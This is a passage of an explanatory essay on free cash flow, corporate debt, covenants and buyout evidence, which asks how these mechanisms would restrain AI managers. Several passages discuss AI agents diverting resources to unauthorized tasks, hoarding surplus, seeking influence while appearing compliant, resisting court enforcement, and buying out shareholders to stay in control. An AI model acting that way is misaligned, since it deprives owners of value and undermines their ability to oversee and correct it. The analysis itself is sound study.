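| Capacity | Diverted | Used productively |
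|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

This agent protects the unauthorized task first, so cutting its resources from 10 to 6 removes only useful work. In the example based on Stulz's model, managers fund good projects before bad ones, so taking their surplus removes waste.

Other assumptions give a better result. In Pinter's main model, useful work becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, so a small cut in capacity reduces both useful work and diversion. In a multi-period version, every unit of capacity comes with its own unauthorized task, and after an economic loss reduces capacity by 20 percent, the share that agents divert falls from 10 to about 7.5 percent. Withdrawing resources therefore works better if the unauthorized task shrinks with the budget than if the agent can still do just as much of it with a smaller budget.

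In the model, market prices partly limit how much agents divert. When agents throughout the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labor, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, which discourages agents from diverting even more.

The risk of a common loss works in the opposite direction. Diversion at one firm can harm others, for example by disrupting shared systems. Pinter assumes that a common loss reduces profits but not the agent's score. An agent that expects a loss therefore has less reason to do useful work, and its diversion makes the loss more likely. This feedback would disappear if the loss reduced the score and profits by the same proportion.

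Together, these effects can produce two stable equilibria. In one of Pinter's examples, agents divert about 3 percent of capacity when they expect little diversion elsewhere and about 87 percent when they expect a lot. A third equilibrium, at around 35 percent, is unstable. The example is extreme, because a common loss destroys 99 percent of output.

Pinter also asked four AI models to suggest plausible values. Each of their 12 sets of central estimates gave a single equilibrium, with diversion between 1 and 6.6 percent. This is weak evidence that the danger is small, since the low diversion came largely from the models' own assumptions.

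None of the extensions includes debt or a payout rule. Owners receive everything left after wages, so the agent never holds surplus cash. The multi-period version does not allow bonds. The closest substitutes are charges on computing capacity and spending on verification.

In the one-sector model, when agents divert some capacity and risk feedback isn't too strong, owners install too much capacity because they ignore their effect on wages and common risk. A small coordinated cut in capacity then makes people better off. With two sectors, such a cut can make people worse off. In Pinter's numerical example, a small charge on one sector's capacity raises welfare, while a charge on the other's lowers it.

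Verification, such as hidden tests of the agent's work, reduces ψ. Halving ψ to 5 in the fixed-price example would cut diversion from 4 to 1.5. When every firm verifies more, wages rise and offset part of the benefit. But Pinter finds that moving a little spending from capacity to verification can raise welfare even when extra verification alone would not.

In the fixed-price example, debt would reduce diversion only if default made the agent worse off. An interest payment that only reduced profit by a fixed amount would leave v unchanged, so the agent would still divert 4. Suppose capacity is 10, each unit of useful work earns 2, there is no common risk, and the firm owes 16. If the agent diverts 4, the firm earns 12 and defaults. To avoid default, the agent would have to cut diversion to 2, which would lower J by about 1.1. It would do so only if default would lower J by more than that.

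A loss that hit other firms too would make this debt less useful. If it destroyed a quarter of the firm's income, the 16 would fall to 12 and the firm would default even though its agent had limited diversion to 2. Even an agent that diverted nothing would leave the firm with only 15. Creditors would have to decide which firms' defaults were their managers' fault.

### Modest losses or correlated failure

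Economists disagree with some AI safety researchers about how serious such failures could become. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that losses from delegation probably grow roughly in proportion to the amount of activity delegated. On that view, if a bad project costs a firm 2.7, a firm ten times as large might lose 27, but its owners would also receive ten times the benefits. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet they typically find only modest losses. Hanson imagines a rich 12-year-old who needs someone to manage a fortune, and doubts that a more capable manager would leave the child worse off.

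Hanson is replying to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who fears that AI systems will pursue easily measured goals at the expense of what people want. Christiano also fears that some systems might seek influence while appearing to meet whatever standard people apply. In the passages Hanson quotes, Christiano warns that an automated corporation "may just take the money and run." He expects society eventually to reach a point where it couldn't recover from a "correlated automation failure," in which many systems fail together.

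This scenario can arise without a large loss on any one task. An AI manager could do good work, keep 5 of its surplus of 60 each year, and have 50 after ten years even without interest. Agency models usually measure what the agent takes while doing the job and leave out what it might later do with the accumulated 50. Hanson accepts that AI systems might save their earnings and eventually control most capital, but treats this as a separate concern from Christiano's. A required payout would partly address both concerns, because a manager that pays out its surplus every year has less to use later.

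The existing models also provide less reassurance than Hanson suggests. They rarely include an agent that reasons better than its principal, and they usually assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. In Hart and Moore's model, for example, the lender knows that the manager can divert cash but not physical assets. A more capable manager might take value in a way the lender had never considered, and we cannot use the model to estimate how likely that is. Most agency models also assume that courts can enforce contracts, which might not be true if AI systems became powerful enough to resist the courts. Owners would then have a strong reason to stop using such managers, if they noticed in time that enforcement was failing.

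Hanson lists unique agents and agents who can coordinate among the conditions that make delegation harder. AI managers may be easy to replace, which would make delegation easier, but many copies of one system might coordinate easily, which would make it harder.

However, common control can either increase or reduce diversion in Pinter's model. An AI system that directs many firms gains more from the lower wages that diversion causes, but it also takes more account of the common loss.

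Hanson thinks those who expect AI to be different bear the burden of argument. That is reasonable when a single firm defaults while its bank, the courts and rival AI systems are working normally. His argument is much less persuasive if the lender and the replacement manager both depend on the system that has failed, because debt then transfers control to someone who cannot use it.

### Managers that follow instructions

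Owners might not need debt if their AI manager followed instructions, because they could tell it to fund every good project and pay out the rest. In Pinter's model, an agent with a misaligned objective can also divert nothing, if it values the unauthorized score too little to give up useful work for it. Owners would gain nothing by threatening such an agent with default.

An obedient manager would still make mistakes, and it might follow a badly written instruction too literally. Owners also may not know whether their manager is obedient. Debt could protect them in that case, as bail does in Grossman and Hart's comparison, but a firm that commits to a fixed payment bears the cost even when its manager would have behaved well without it.

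In the earlier example with equally likely good and bad years, the expected loss without debt is 14.5 with a manager who spends everything and 2.5 with an obedient one. With a fixed payment of 60, the expected loss is 10 with either manager. The owners should therefore choose the payment only if they think the probability of obedience is below 37.5 percent.

If the waste were as mild as in the first example, the fixed payment would be a mistake no matter how little the owners trusted their manager. A payment due only in good years would keep the expected loss at 2.5 whether or not the manager was obedient, provided the owners could get an estimate of the good projects from someone other than the manager.

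## Tests using cash windfalls

The value of a compulsory payout depends on what managers would otherwise do with the money. Economists have tried to learn this by studying cash that firms receive more or less by accident. For example, a firm might have already set aside the 80 it needs for its good projects when it wins 60 in an old lawsuit. Its projects are no better than before, so the whole 60 is free cash flow, and a researcher can check whether shareholders ever receive it.

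Ordinary changes in cash flow are harder to interpret than windfalls. Firms usually invest more when they have more cash, but this may be because firms with strong earnings also have better projects. They may have put off good projects because outside finance was too expensive, as in Myers and Majluf's model. Or their managers may be wasting the money, as Jensen argued.

If a firm spends more on projects after a true windfall, better prospects can't explain the increase. But the firm may be spending the money because outside finance was too expensive or because its managers are wasteful, so a researcher still has to find out whether the extra projects were good, or study firms that had no good projects left.

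### The case for costly outside finance

Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen argued in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (1988) that many firms invest when they have cash because they cannot raise money cheaply. They studied more than 400 American manufacturers and assumed that firms paying very low dividends needed to keep their cash. In those firms, an extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 46 cents more investment, compared with 23 cents in firms that paid high dividends. If Jensen's theory is right, the response should be stronger in mature firms with cash to spare.

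Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales went back to the 49 firms with the lowest dividends and read their annual reports. They concluded in 1997 that these firms could have invested more in about 85 percent of the years studied, using cash or credit they already had. Investment followed cash flow most closely in the firms that seemed least short of money. A close link between cash flow and investment is therefore an unreliable sign of financing constraints, and it doesn't prove waste either.

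The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2012) describes research by Sudipto Dasgupta, Thomas Noe and Zhen Wang in which firms first used extra cash to reduce debt and build reserves, and invested more only later. Researchers who followed firms for only a year might miss the later investment and conclude that managers had left the money alone.

### Eleven firms that won lawsuits

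Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, searched newspaper indexes for 1980 to 1986 and found 110 companies that had won or lost lawsuits. They dropped firms that had lost, firms with missing records, small awards, and cases in which the outcome might have changed a firm's prospects, for example by restraining an active competitor. That left 11 firms, most of which had sued over discontinued products or old breaches of contract. The median award was $8.9 million after taxes and legal fees, but Pennzoil won $2.3 billion from Texaco.

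These firms had few good uses for the money. Blanchard and colleagues judged this by Tobin's q, measured as a firm's market value divided by the book value of its assets. A ratio below 1 suggests that investors expect a dollar invested in the business to be worth less than a dollar. The median was 0.52, or 0.35 if the market value already included the full award. Managers loyal to shareholders should have paid out most of the money even if outside finance was expensive, so this sample can help separate waste from financing constraints.

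| What changed after the award | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Yearly capital spending, compared with before | +6% |
| Total acquisitions in the award year and the next three | 101% |
| Dividends, compared with before | 0% |
| Share repurchases, compared with before | +15% |
| Cash pay of the top three executives, compared with before | +16% |
| Long-term debt, compared with before | +15% |

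The rows don't add up to 100 percent because each is a separate median and firms also borrowed. Some acquisitions had little to do with the firm's business. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection agency, and disposed of two of its three new businesses within two years.

In most repurchases, the company bought out a large outside shareholder who might have challenged its managers. Berkey Photo paid more than the market price for the 16 percent stake of its largest shareholder, which had been planning to raise it to 45 percent. An AI manager that wanted to stay in control would have the same reason to buy out such a shareholder.

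The three firms that made no significant acquisitions all merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a firm holding plenty of cash attracts buyers, so managers can protect their independence by spending the cash, even badly. In Zwiebel's model the threat of takeover leads managers to accept debt, but here it may have encouraged waste.

The cost of raising outside money explains part of what happened. Jamesbury, an equipment maker, began building a plant after its award, and its share value rose by more than the award. Myers and Majluf's theory would predict this for a firm that had lacked money for a good project. Other firms used their awards to close failing businesses, which can be expensive. When UNC Resources shut its uranium operations, it faced environmental cleanup costs equal to about 54 percent of its award.

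The pattern of acquisitions, buyouts and executive pay is good evidence that managers served themselves, but 11 mostly troubled firms cannot show how common this is. The size of the loss is also uncertain. The median firm ended up worth $31 million less on one measure than if the money it invested had instead earned 10 percent in an account, but the median loss was close to zero on another measure.

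### Oil money in other businesses

The price of oil fell by about half in 1986, which reduced oil companies' cash without directly harming their other businesses. Owen Lamont used this shock in *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) to study 40 non-oil units belonging to 26 oil companies. The companies cut investment in these units significantly compared with the median for each industry. The cuts were mainly in units that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985.

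Lamont's result suggests that cash from one business can pay for investment in another, but he did not measure whether that investment was worthwhile. The price fall might have stopped good projects or ended subsidies to bad ones, like the diversification Jensen criticized at Mobil and Exxon. Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, doubts the result. He found that most of the companies were rich in cash and few behaved as if they were short of it.

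The Persian Gulf crisis of 1990 produced the opposite shock. Oil prices rose briefly, which gave producers a one-time gain but left their investment opportunities unchanged. Harford and Haushalter (1998), in *The Allocation of Free Cash Flow*, found that most producers used the money to expand. Costly finance and conflicts between managers and shareholders each explained some of the differences among firms, and neither clearly explained more than the other. Firms whose managers owned more of the shares put less into expansion, as agency theory predicts.

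### Bids for offshore oil and gas

The US government auctions leases to explore for oil and gas under the Gulf of Mexico. Firms submit sealed bids, the highest bidder pays what it offered, and public records show whether the tract later proved productive. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2005), in *Profitable Investments or Dissipated Cash?*, used these records to compare the leases firms bought when they had more cash than usual with those they bought when they had less.

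The draft *Cash Flow and Investment Project Outcomes* (2003) covers about 120 firms between 1963 and 1999. The average lease sold for $12.5 million in 2000 dollars. When a firm's cash flow rose by 1 percent, it spent about 0.4 percent more on leases, after allowing for differences among firms and years. It bought about the same number of tracts, of about the same size, but paid more for each.

If the firms had lacked money for good leases, or if the extra cash was a sign of better prospects, the number of productive tracts should have risen with cash. It didn't, and the tracts for which firms paid more because they had more cash were, on average, less likely to be productive. Because the study measures how the projects turned out, it can identify waste without a true windfall.

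Suppose a firm buys four tracts for 10 each in a lean year and finds oil under one of them. In a rich year it pays 12 each for four similar tracts and again finds oil under one. The firm has spent 8 more for the same result.

Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the managers were making their jobs easier rather than building empires. Limiting the firm's size or number of projects would not have stopped this waste, but a required payout might have, by leaving less money for careless bids.

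The draft also has evidence that the problem can shrink, since the fall in productivity appears mainly before 1985. Many observers believe that the takeovers of the 1980s improved the management of oil companies. But the later estimates are too imprecise to show that the waste ended, and firms still bid more when they had more cash. These leases made up only about 5 percent of the firms' capital spending, so managers may have taken more care with the rest.

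### Acquisitions by cash-rich firms

Acquisitions offer a larger sample, because stock price reactions give an immediate, if imperfect, measure of each one's value. Harford (1999), in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, found that cash-rich firms were more likely to attempt acquisitions, including ones in unrelated businesses. Their bids destroyed seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash they held, and operating performance declined after the mergers.

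A loss of 0.07 per unit is much closer to the mild waste in the opening example than to the 0.4 used to illustrate Stulz's model. With 0.07 in that illustration instead, a fixed debt payment would help shareholders only if the chance of a bad year was below about 22 percent. The comparison is rough because Harford's figure includes excess cash that the bidder didn't spend, so the loss on each dollar spent could be higher.

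Lie and Liu, in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, reject Harford's interpretation. They examined 2,785 acquisitions from 1985 to 2015, compared with Harford's 487 from 1977 to 1993, and separated them by how the buyer paid. Across the whole sample, the market again reacted worse to buyers with more cash. But this relationship was strong in deals paid for entirely with shares and absent in deals paid for with cash, the kind Jensen's theory is mainly about.

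Lie and Liu think investors become suspicious when a firm with plenty of cash offers its own shares instead, because this suggests managers consider the shares overpriced. They also found no sign that cash made firms more likely to buy other companies. Gao and Mohamed (2018), in *Cash-rich acquirers do not always make bad acquisitions*, found that cash-rich buyers did better on average than cash-poor ones, especially when they had trouble raising outside finance.

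Harford's result gives only weak support to the idea that spare cash causes bad acquisitions, because managers largely choose how much cash to hold, and a manager who expects a good deal has a reason to save for it. Cash from a lawsuit award isn't saved up in this way.

In 2006, Scott Richardson estimated how much of their free cash flow firms overinvest. He predicted each firm's new investment from its growth prospects, past investment and other characteristics, and counted spending above the prediction as overinvestment. By this measure, firms with positive free cash flow overinvested about 20 percent of it on average.

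Richardson's method sets average overinvestment across all firms to zero, so a firm counts as overinvesting if it spends more than similar firms do, whether or not its projects have negative net present value. Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of overinvestment of free cash flow*, agrees that the evidence suggests that investment responds too strongly to cash flow, but sees serious problems in Richardson's attempt to identify why.

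### The repatriation tax holiday

American multinationals once owed extra US tax when they brought foreign profits home. At a US rate of 35 percent, a firm that earned $100 abroad and paid $20 in tax there would owe another $15. The Homeland Investment Act of 2004 temporarily cut this tax, and supporters in Congress predicted that firms would use the money to create more than 500,000 jobs. Firms brought home $299 billion in 2005, up from an average of $62 billion a year between 2000 and 2004.

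In *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes estimated where the money went. Firms that brought money home might already have been planning to spend it or pay it out, so the researchers predicted each firm's repatriations from features that predated the law, such as low foreign tax rates. They found that each additional dollar brought home raised payouts to shareholders by 60 to 92 cents, mostly through share repurchases. An earlier version (Dharmapala and colleagues, 2009) put the figure at almost a dollar. Domestic investment, employment and research spending did not increase.

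The Treasury had barred firms from using this money for dividends, share repurchases or executive pay. The rule had little effect because firms could use the money in place of other cash. A firm that had set aside American cash for new projects could pay for them with money from abroad instead, then give the American cash to shareholders. An owner who restricts what an AI manager may do with one bank account would have the same problem if the manager also controlled other accounts.

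The results suggest that most of these firms weren't short of money at home. Some even sent capital to their foreign subsidiaries while bringing profits back. The typical firm also didn't waste the cash, unlike many of the lawsuit winners. But payouts rose with repatriations only in firms with strong corporate governance, so a surplus may reach shareholders mainly where they already have some power over managers.

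Other researchers dispute the payout estimate of 60 to 92 cents. Michael Faulkender and Mitchell Petersen attributed the higher payouts to an existing upward trend, and they found that domestic investment rose in a group of firms that had trouble raising money. Dharmapala and colleagues reply that the data behind that finding cover fewer than half of American multinationals. McBride reports in *Repatriated Foreign Earnings Do Not Mainly Go To Shareholder Payouts* that Thomas Brennan of Northwestern University also rejects the estimate.

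### Spending on AI data centers

Since 2025, investors and economists have argued over whether large technology firms are spending too much on data centers for AI. One reason to suspect waste is that these firms' older businesses bring in a great deal of cash, which managers can invest without first persuading outside investors. But AI may have given the firms unusually good projects, in which case Jensen would want them to keep the money.

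*Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) cites an estimate that data centers announced or planned in the United States could require $8.2 trillion between 2026 and 2032, including power infrastructure and computing equipment. That is about $1.2 trillion a year, or 2.8 percent of GDP, compared with 2.4 percent for building the railroads and 0.8 percent for the telecom networks. The estimate covers all developers, so it does not measure what the large technology firms will spend from their own cash.

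Reported free cash flow cannot settle the argument, because spending on a data center reduces it by the same amount whether the investment is good or bad. Net present value is also hard to judge, because it depends on the return that investors require, which can change. In Caballero's model, high share prices encourage firms to build AI capital, which does work that people used to do. Income then shifts from workers to owners of capital, who save more of it. The extra saving eventually lowers the required return, which can justify the high share prices. The project that turned 60 into 63 loses about 2.7 at a cost of capital of 10 percent, but it would gain about 0.6 at 4 percent.

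This outcome depends on investors continuing to expect it. If they lose confidence, share prices and investment can both collapse, and data centers that had seemed worth building may no longer be worth it. Caballero's model produces such a crash without any conflict between managers and shareholders, so a crash would not prove that managers had knowingly wasted free cash flow.

None of this tests the effect of a cash windfall, because the AI boom has changed firms' investment opportunities as well as their cash. A better test would resemble the study of oil leases and compare the returns on data centers that firms paid for from surplus cash with the returns on similar ones that needed outside money. Firms that use separate financing vehicles would make that comparison harder. Developers have also yet to build many of the planned data centers, and nobody knows what those centers will earn.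 Even a clear result would provide little direct evidence of how an AI manager would spend a surplus, because the managers in this dispute are human.

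## Tests using buyouts, recapitalizations and loan covenants

Another way to test Jensen's theory is to study firms that borrowed heavily and gave the proceeds to their shareholders. Interest payments restrain the managers of these firms, and the loan contracts usually also let lenders limit a firm's spending or take some of its cash long before it misses a payment.

### How lenders control cash before default

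A covenant is a term in a loan contract that restricts the borrower or gives the lender rights when the borrower crosses a stated limit. Many covenants use financial ratios. For example, a loan might require a firm to keep its debt below five times its EBITDA, which is its yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. If a firm owes 600 and its EBITDA falls from 150 to 110, its debt rises from 4 to about 5.5 times EBITDA, which breaches the covenant even if the firm has paid every bill on time.

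The lender can demand full repayment after such a breach but more often waives the breach in return for a fee, a higher interest rate or tighter limits. This power depends on when the covenant applies. A firm must meet a maintenance covenant every quarter, but an incurrence covenant applies only when the firm takes a particular step, such as borrowing more or paying a dividend. A bad year alone can therefore put a firm in breach of a maintenance covenant but not an incurrence covenant.

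Other covenants directly restrict dividends, acquisitions or investment. Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi reported in 2009 that 32 percent of the bank loan agreements they examined, all with public companies, explicitly limited capital spending.

Some loans also have a cash sweep, which makes the firm use part of its excess cash to repay the loan early. The contract typically defines excess cash as what remains after operating costs, taxes, debt payments and capital spending. Suppose a firm has 140 left before capital spending, and its good projects cost 80. If it funds only those projects, its excess cash is 60, and a 50 percent sweep takes 30. But if the manager also spends the 60 on a bad project, that counts as capital spending, so there is no excess cash to sweep. Lenders can prevent this by limiting how much capital spending the firm may deduct.

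If the lender knows to set that limit at 80, a full sweep works like the payment in the example based on Stulz's model that is due only in good years. A 50 percent sweep takes 30 in good years and nothing in bad ones. Its expected loss is 8.5, compared with 10 for the fixed payment of 60.

Project finance gives lenders much closer control. Investors set up a company to build and run a single asset, such as a power plant, and the company's customers pay into an account that the lenders control. The lenders' agent releases the money in a fixed order. In the invented example below, owners receive money only if the cash left after operating costs is at least 1.3 times the interest and principal due.

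| Use of the money | Receipts of 100 | Receipts of 90 | Receipts of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Interest | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Principal | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Added to reserve | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| Held in the account | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Paid to owners | 15 | 0 | 0 |

With receipts of 100, the company has 60 to cover debt payments of 40, a ratio of 1.5, so the owners receive the remaining 15. With receipts of 90, the ratio is only 1.25, and the agent holds back the remaining 5. With receipts of 70, the company has to take 10 from its reserve to pay the lenders.

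An AI manager in this arrangement would never have free use of the surplus, whatever its aims. It could still waste money through operating costs, which are paid first. If it raised them from 40 to 55, the lenders would still receive their 40 and the owners would get nothing. Lenders therefore usually require the company to follow an approved budget. That is practical for a power plant with predictable costs, but a firm whose opportunities change every month would constantly need permission to spend.

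### Management buyouts

In a leveraged buyout, a small group of investors buys all of a company's shares, mostly with borrowed money that the company must repay. If the company's existing managers take some of the new shares, the deal is called a management buyout. Steven Kaplan's *The Effects of Management Buyouts on Operating Performance and Value* (1989) studied 76 large American management buyouts completed between 1980 and 1986.

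Kaplan and Stein (1991), in *The Evolution of Buyout Pricing and Financial Structure*, restate some of Kaplan's results. EBITDA was 15.6 percent higher in the first year after the buyout than in the last year before it, and 30.7 percent higher in the second. Capital spending fell by 21.1 percent. Net cash flow (EBITDA minus capital spending) was 41 percent higher in the first year and 96 percent higher in the third. Kaplan also found that the median company's value rose 77 percent more than the market from two months before the buyout was announced until the company was later sold.

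Cutting investment raises net cash flow immediately, whether the cancelled projects were good or bad. The higher earnings make it less likely that these managers were just giving up good projects, but earnings are only available for firms that published accounts, so failed firms may be missing. For buyouts from the late 1980s, Kaplan and Stein had later accounts for 34 of the 50 firms that had not defaulted, but only 8 of the 16 that had defaulted.

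Census data avoid much of this problem. In *The Effects of Leveraged Buyouts on Productivity*, Lichtenberg and Siegel (1989) examined about 1,100 manufacturing plants involved in buyouts between 1981 and 1986. These plants' productivity grew significantly faster than that of other plants in the same industry, while their use of labor and capital tended to decline. This is good evidence that buyouts made firms more efficient.

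Debt's contribution to the improvement is harder to isolate because buyouts also change ownership. Kaplan and Stein found that the management team's median share of the company rose from 5.0 to 22.3 percent. Stulz points out that buyouts also concentrate the remaining shares among a few owners, who can monitor managers more easily. An AI manager has no personal wealth to invest, so a buyout of an AI-run organization might provide the debt and closer monitoring without giving the manager an ownership incentive.

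### Recapitalizations

A leveraged recapitalization comes closer than a buyout to isolating the effect of debt, because the company borrows to make a large payment to its shareholders but remains public and usually keeps its managers. David and Diane Denis studied 39 of these deals in *Managerial Discretion, Organizational Structure, and Corporate Performance* (1993). They found that operating performance improved and capital spending fell, even though ownership and boards changed much less than they do in buyouts. This suggests that debt can restrain managers without a new ownership structure.

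Ownership still seems to matter. *Organizational Form and the Consequences of Highly Leveraged Transactions* (Denis, 1994) compares two supermarket chains that both took on large debts. Safeway's buyout also changed its managers' ownership, its board and its executive pay, while Kroger's recapitalization did not. Denis credits these organizational changes for large differences in how the two chains restructured and how much value they created. Two companies can differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that debt alone may not explain everything that follows a buyout.

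Managers at Sealed Air, an American packaging company, used debt to change their own firm. According to McGraw Hill's *Sealed Air Corporation*, a teaching case adapted from an article by Karen Wruck, the company entered 1989 with $54 million in cash and $33 million in debt. Patents had protected it from competition, and its managers had never needed to think hard about requests for new projects. In June it borrowed $307 million to help pay shareholders a special dividend of $40 a share. The dividend totaled almost $330 million, close to 90 percent of the market value of the company's stock.

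Sealed Air's managers took on debt to create a crisis that would shake employees out of their complacency. Over the next five years, operating profit rose 70 percent while assets grew only 9 percent. Wruck (1994), in *Financial Policy, Internal Control, and Performance*, attributes the improvement to this deliberate use of debt. The managers also changed the pay system, reorganized manufacturing and revised how the company chose its investments. The case is therefore evidence that debt can help willing managers make changes, but it is weaker evidence about managers who want to keep the cash. The approach also depended on employees feeling the pressure, and an AI manager might not respond to a crisis in the same way.

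The restraint weakened as Sealed Air repaid its lenders. A company insider told the magazine CFO that debt had fallen to about $100 million by early 1997, and that Sealed Air had borrowed again to make acquisitions in 1991 and 1995. Institutional shareholders were asking what the company would do next. A firm that keeps generating free cash flow has to borrow again or start paying dividends to keep the restraint.

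Pressure to produce cash can also distort a firm's investments. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Debt Can Hurt Corporate Growth* describes a study by Urs Peyer and Anil Shivdasani of 22 multi-division companies that recapitalized between 1982 and 1994. After taking on the debt, they began to favor divisions that produced cash quickly over those with larger expected long-term returns. CFO's *Debtors Prison* (2001) reports that the companies that managed for short-term cash did decidedly worse than the others over the next three years. Critics thought the study generalized too broadly, and 22 companies is a small sample. But an AI manager instructed above all to meet its debt payments would have the same reason to neglect projects that pay off slowly.

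### Debt and growth across firms

If debt mainly removes free cash flow, it should slow growth in firms with poor opportunities and not affect growth in other firms. Lang, Ofek and Stulz (1994, published in 1996) found this pattern in *Leverage, Investment, and Firm Growth*. Firms with more debt grew less afterwards, but only if they had a low Tobin's q, the ratio of market value to asset value.

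Firms that expect to grow slowly may choose to borrow more, so debt could predict slow growth without causing it. Lang and colleagues found that their result held even when they allowed leverage to depend on future growth. They also found slower growth in the individual business segments of diversified companies with more debt. But a low q doesn't prove that the lost growth would have been wasteful. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that investors may have failed to recognize some firms' opportunities, and that debt overhang may have stopped others from using theirs.

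In *Equity ownership and the two faces of debt*, McConnell and Servaes (1995) found that more debt was associated with higher value in low-growth firms and lower value in high-growth firms. This fits Jensen's claim that debt suits firms with few good projects, but it doesn't show that borrowing would raise the value of any particular firm.

*Debt and Corporate Performance* examines 573 failed takeovers, in which managers had a clear reason to borrow. Targets whose debt rose by more than the median cut capital spending, sold assets and reduced employment. Their operating cash flow rose, and their shares did better over the next five years. The companies that added the least debt showed no significant change in investment or cash flow. Managers may have borrowed to make a promise of restraint believable after a challenge to their control, as in Zwiebel's model. But those who borrowed the most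 may already have had the best plans for improvement.

### Firms just either side of a limit

Covenants allow a better comparison because the lender gains power when a firm crosses an exact threshold. Suppose a loan requires a net worth of at least 100, and one firm has 101 while another has 99. Their prospects are probably similar, but only the second firm's lender can demand immediate repayment. If the second firm then cuts investment more than the first, the lender's new power is a likely reason.

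Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts used this design in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008), with covenants on net worth and on the ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. They found that capital spending fell by about 13 percent after a violation. The cuts were concentrated in firms where conflicts of interest and gaps in lenders' information were likely to be worst. This suggests that lenders prevented some waste by managers, but Chava and Roberts did not measure the value of the cancelled projects. The comparison would also be less reliable if managers adjusted their accounts to stay just above the limit.

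In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012), Nini, Smith and Sufi found that between 10 and 20 percent of American nonfinancial companies reported a covenant violation in their filings in any given year from 1996 to 2008. After a violation, companies made fewer acquisitions, cut capital spending, reduced their debt and became more likely to replace their chief executive. Operating performance and share prices then improved, which makes it harder to argue that lenders were mostly blocking good projects.

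Payments to shareholders also fell, because lenders intervene to protect their own repayment. If a company that has violated a covenant has a surplus of 60, its shareholders might want a dividend while its lender wants part of the loan repaid. Either payment takes the 60 out of the manager's control, and repayment also helps the shareholders by reducing the debt that ranks ahead of them. If the lender instead insists on a larger cash reserve, the 60 stays in the company, where the manager could still use it.

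These studies are the best evidence that lenders can restrain managers even when the company hasn't missed a payment. Lenders' influence over who runs the company would also be useful against an AI manager, since they could demand that the board replace it with a different system. But most companies that violate covenants have already had trouble. Like the control terms in venture capital contracts, covenants may never affect a mature company with steady earnings.

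### When the debt was too large

Kaplan and Stein found that later buyouts defaulted more often. By February 1991, none of the buyouts in their sample from before 1983 had missed a debt payment, compared with 4 of 39 from 1983 to 1985. For 1986 to 1988, they report 14 defaults among 66 buyouts in one place and imply 16 in another. Some of these later firms were still in trouble, so the final number was likely to be higher.

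The managers of the later buyouts do not seem to have been much more wasteful than those of earlier ones. Kaplan and Stein found no significant difference over time in how operating performance changed after the deal. Opler (1992) studied 44 of the largest buyouts of 1985 to 1989 and found that their profit margins improved about as much as those in earlier deals.

Buyout debts had become much harder to pay by 1988, because buyers were paying more for each dollar of cash flow and banks wanted their money back sooner. In the median buyout that year, cash flow after capital spending covered only 41 percent of the interest and principal due in an average year soon after the deal. The firm would have needed to increase that cash flow by 144 percent to pay its lenders from operations, well above the 96 percent increase that Kaplan found by the third year of earlier buyouts. Firms could sell assets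 to make up the difference, and Kaplan and Stein think banks shortened their repayment schedules partly to force such sales.

The people arranging these deals also had less to lose. Before 1984, managers typically kept shares in the new company worth 57 percent of their holdings in the old one, compared with 35 percent from 1985 to 1988. Investment banks and other advisers collected larger upfront fees. Lenders often owned shares in the early buyouts, which reduced their conflicts with shareholders, but this became much less common. Firms also sold more of their debt to the public, and scattered bondholders are harder to bargain with after a default.

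Similarly, 31 percent of the firms that recapitalized between 1985 and 1988 later became distressed, according to *Causes of Financial Distress Following Leveraged Recapitalizations* (Denis and Denis, 1995). Industry-wide problems hurt their performance, and they raised surprisingly little from selling assets. Asset sales are an unreliable source of cash when other firms in the same industry need to sell at the same time.

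Andrade and Kaplan studied distress after the heavily indebted deals of the 1980s and found unexpected cuts in capital spending, unwanted asset sales, and costly delays in restructuring. Most of this harm came before the firms entered Chapter 11, so debt can damage a firm well before a court becomes involved, while the same managers are still running it.

Later, larger buyouts repeated some of these mistakes. The think tank CEPR (2014) describes the bankruptcy of Energy Future Holdings, a Texas power company that private equity firms had bought in 2007. The company defaulted on $35.8 billion of bonds and loans, then the largest default on a leveraged buyout. Its buyers had expected high natural gas prices to keep electricity prices up, but gas prices fell and the company's debt payments did not fall with them.

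Newer research on private equity has found mixed effects. In *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts*, Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and colleagues examined thousands of American buyouts between 1980 and 2013. Productivity rose on average compared with similar firms, and rose much more after deals made when credit was tight. Employment fell after buyouts of public companies but grew after buyouts of private ones. Given these differences, the same amount of debt is unlikely to have the same effect in every buyout. The results for tight credit also fit the late 1980s, when easy credit financed many of the weakest deals.

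### Loans with fewer covenants

Lenders now make much less use of the power that Chava and Roberts studied. Thomas Griffin, Greg Nini and David Smith found in *Losing Control?* that the share of American public companies reporting a covenant violation each year fell by about 70 percent between 1997 and 2016. They attribute much of the fall to looser covenants, as lenders became more willing to miss early signs of trouble in return for fewer false alarms at healthy firms.

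The change went furthest in leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have large debts. Banks arrange these loans but sell most of them to investment funds. "Covenant-lite" loans, which have no maintenance covenants, made up about a quarter of new American leveraged loans in 2007 and about nine-tenths by the early 2020s, and they still dominated the market in 2025. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, have kept maintenance covenants more often in loans to midsize firms than in the largest deals, where they compete with covenant-lite loans. Loose contracts can also let a borrower move valuable assets out of its lenders' reach.

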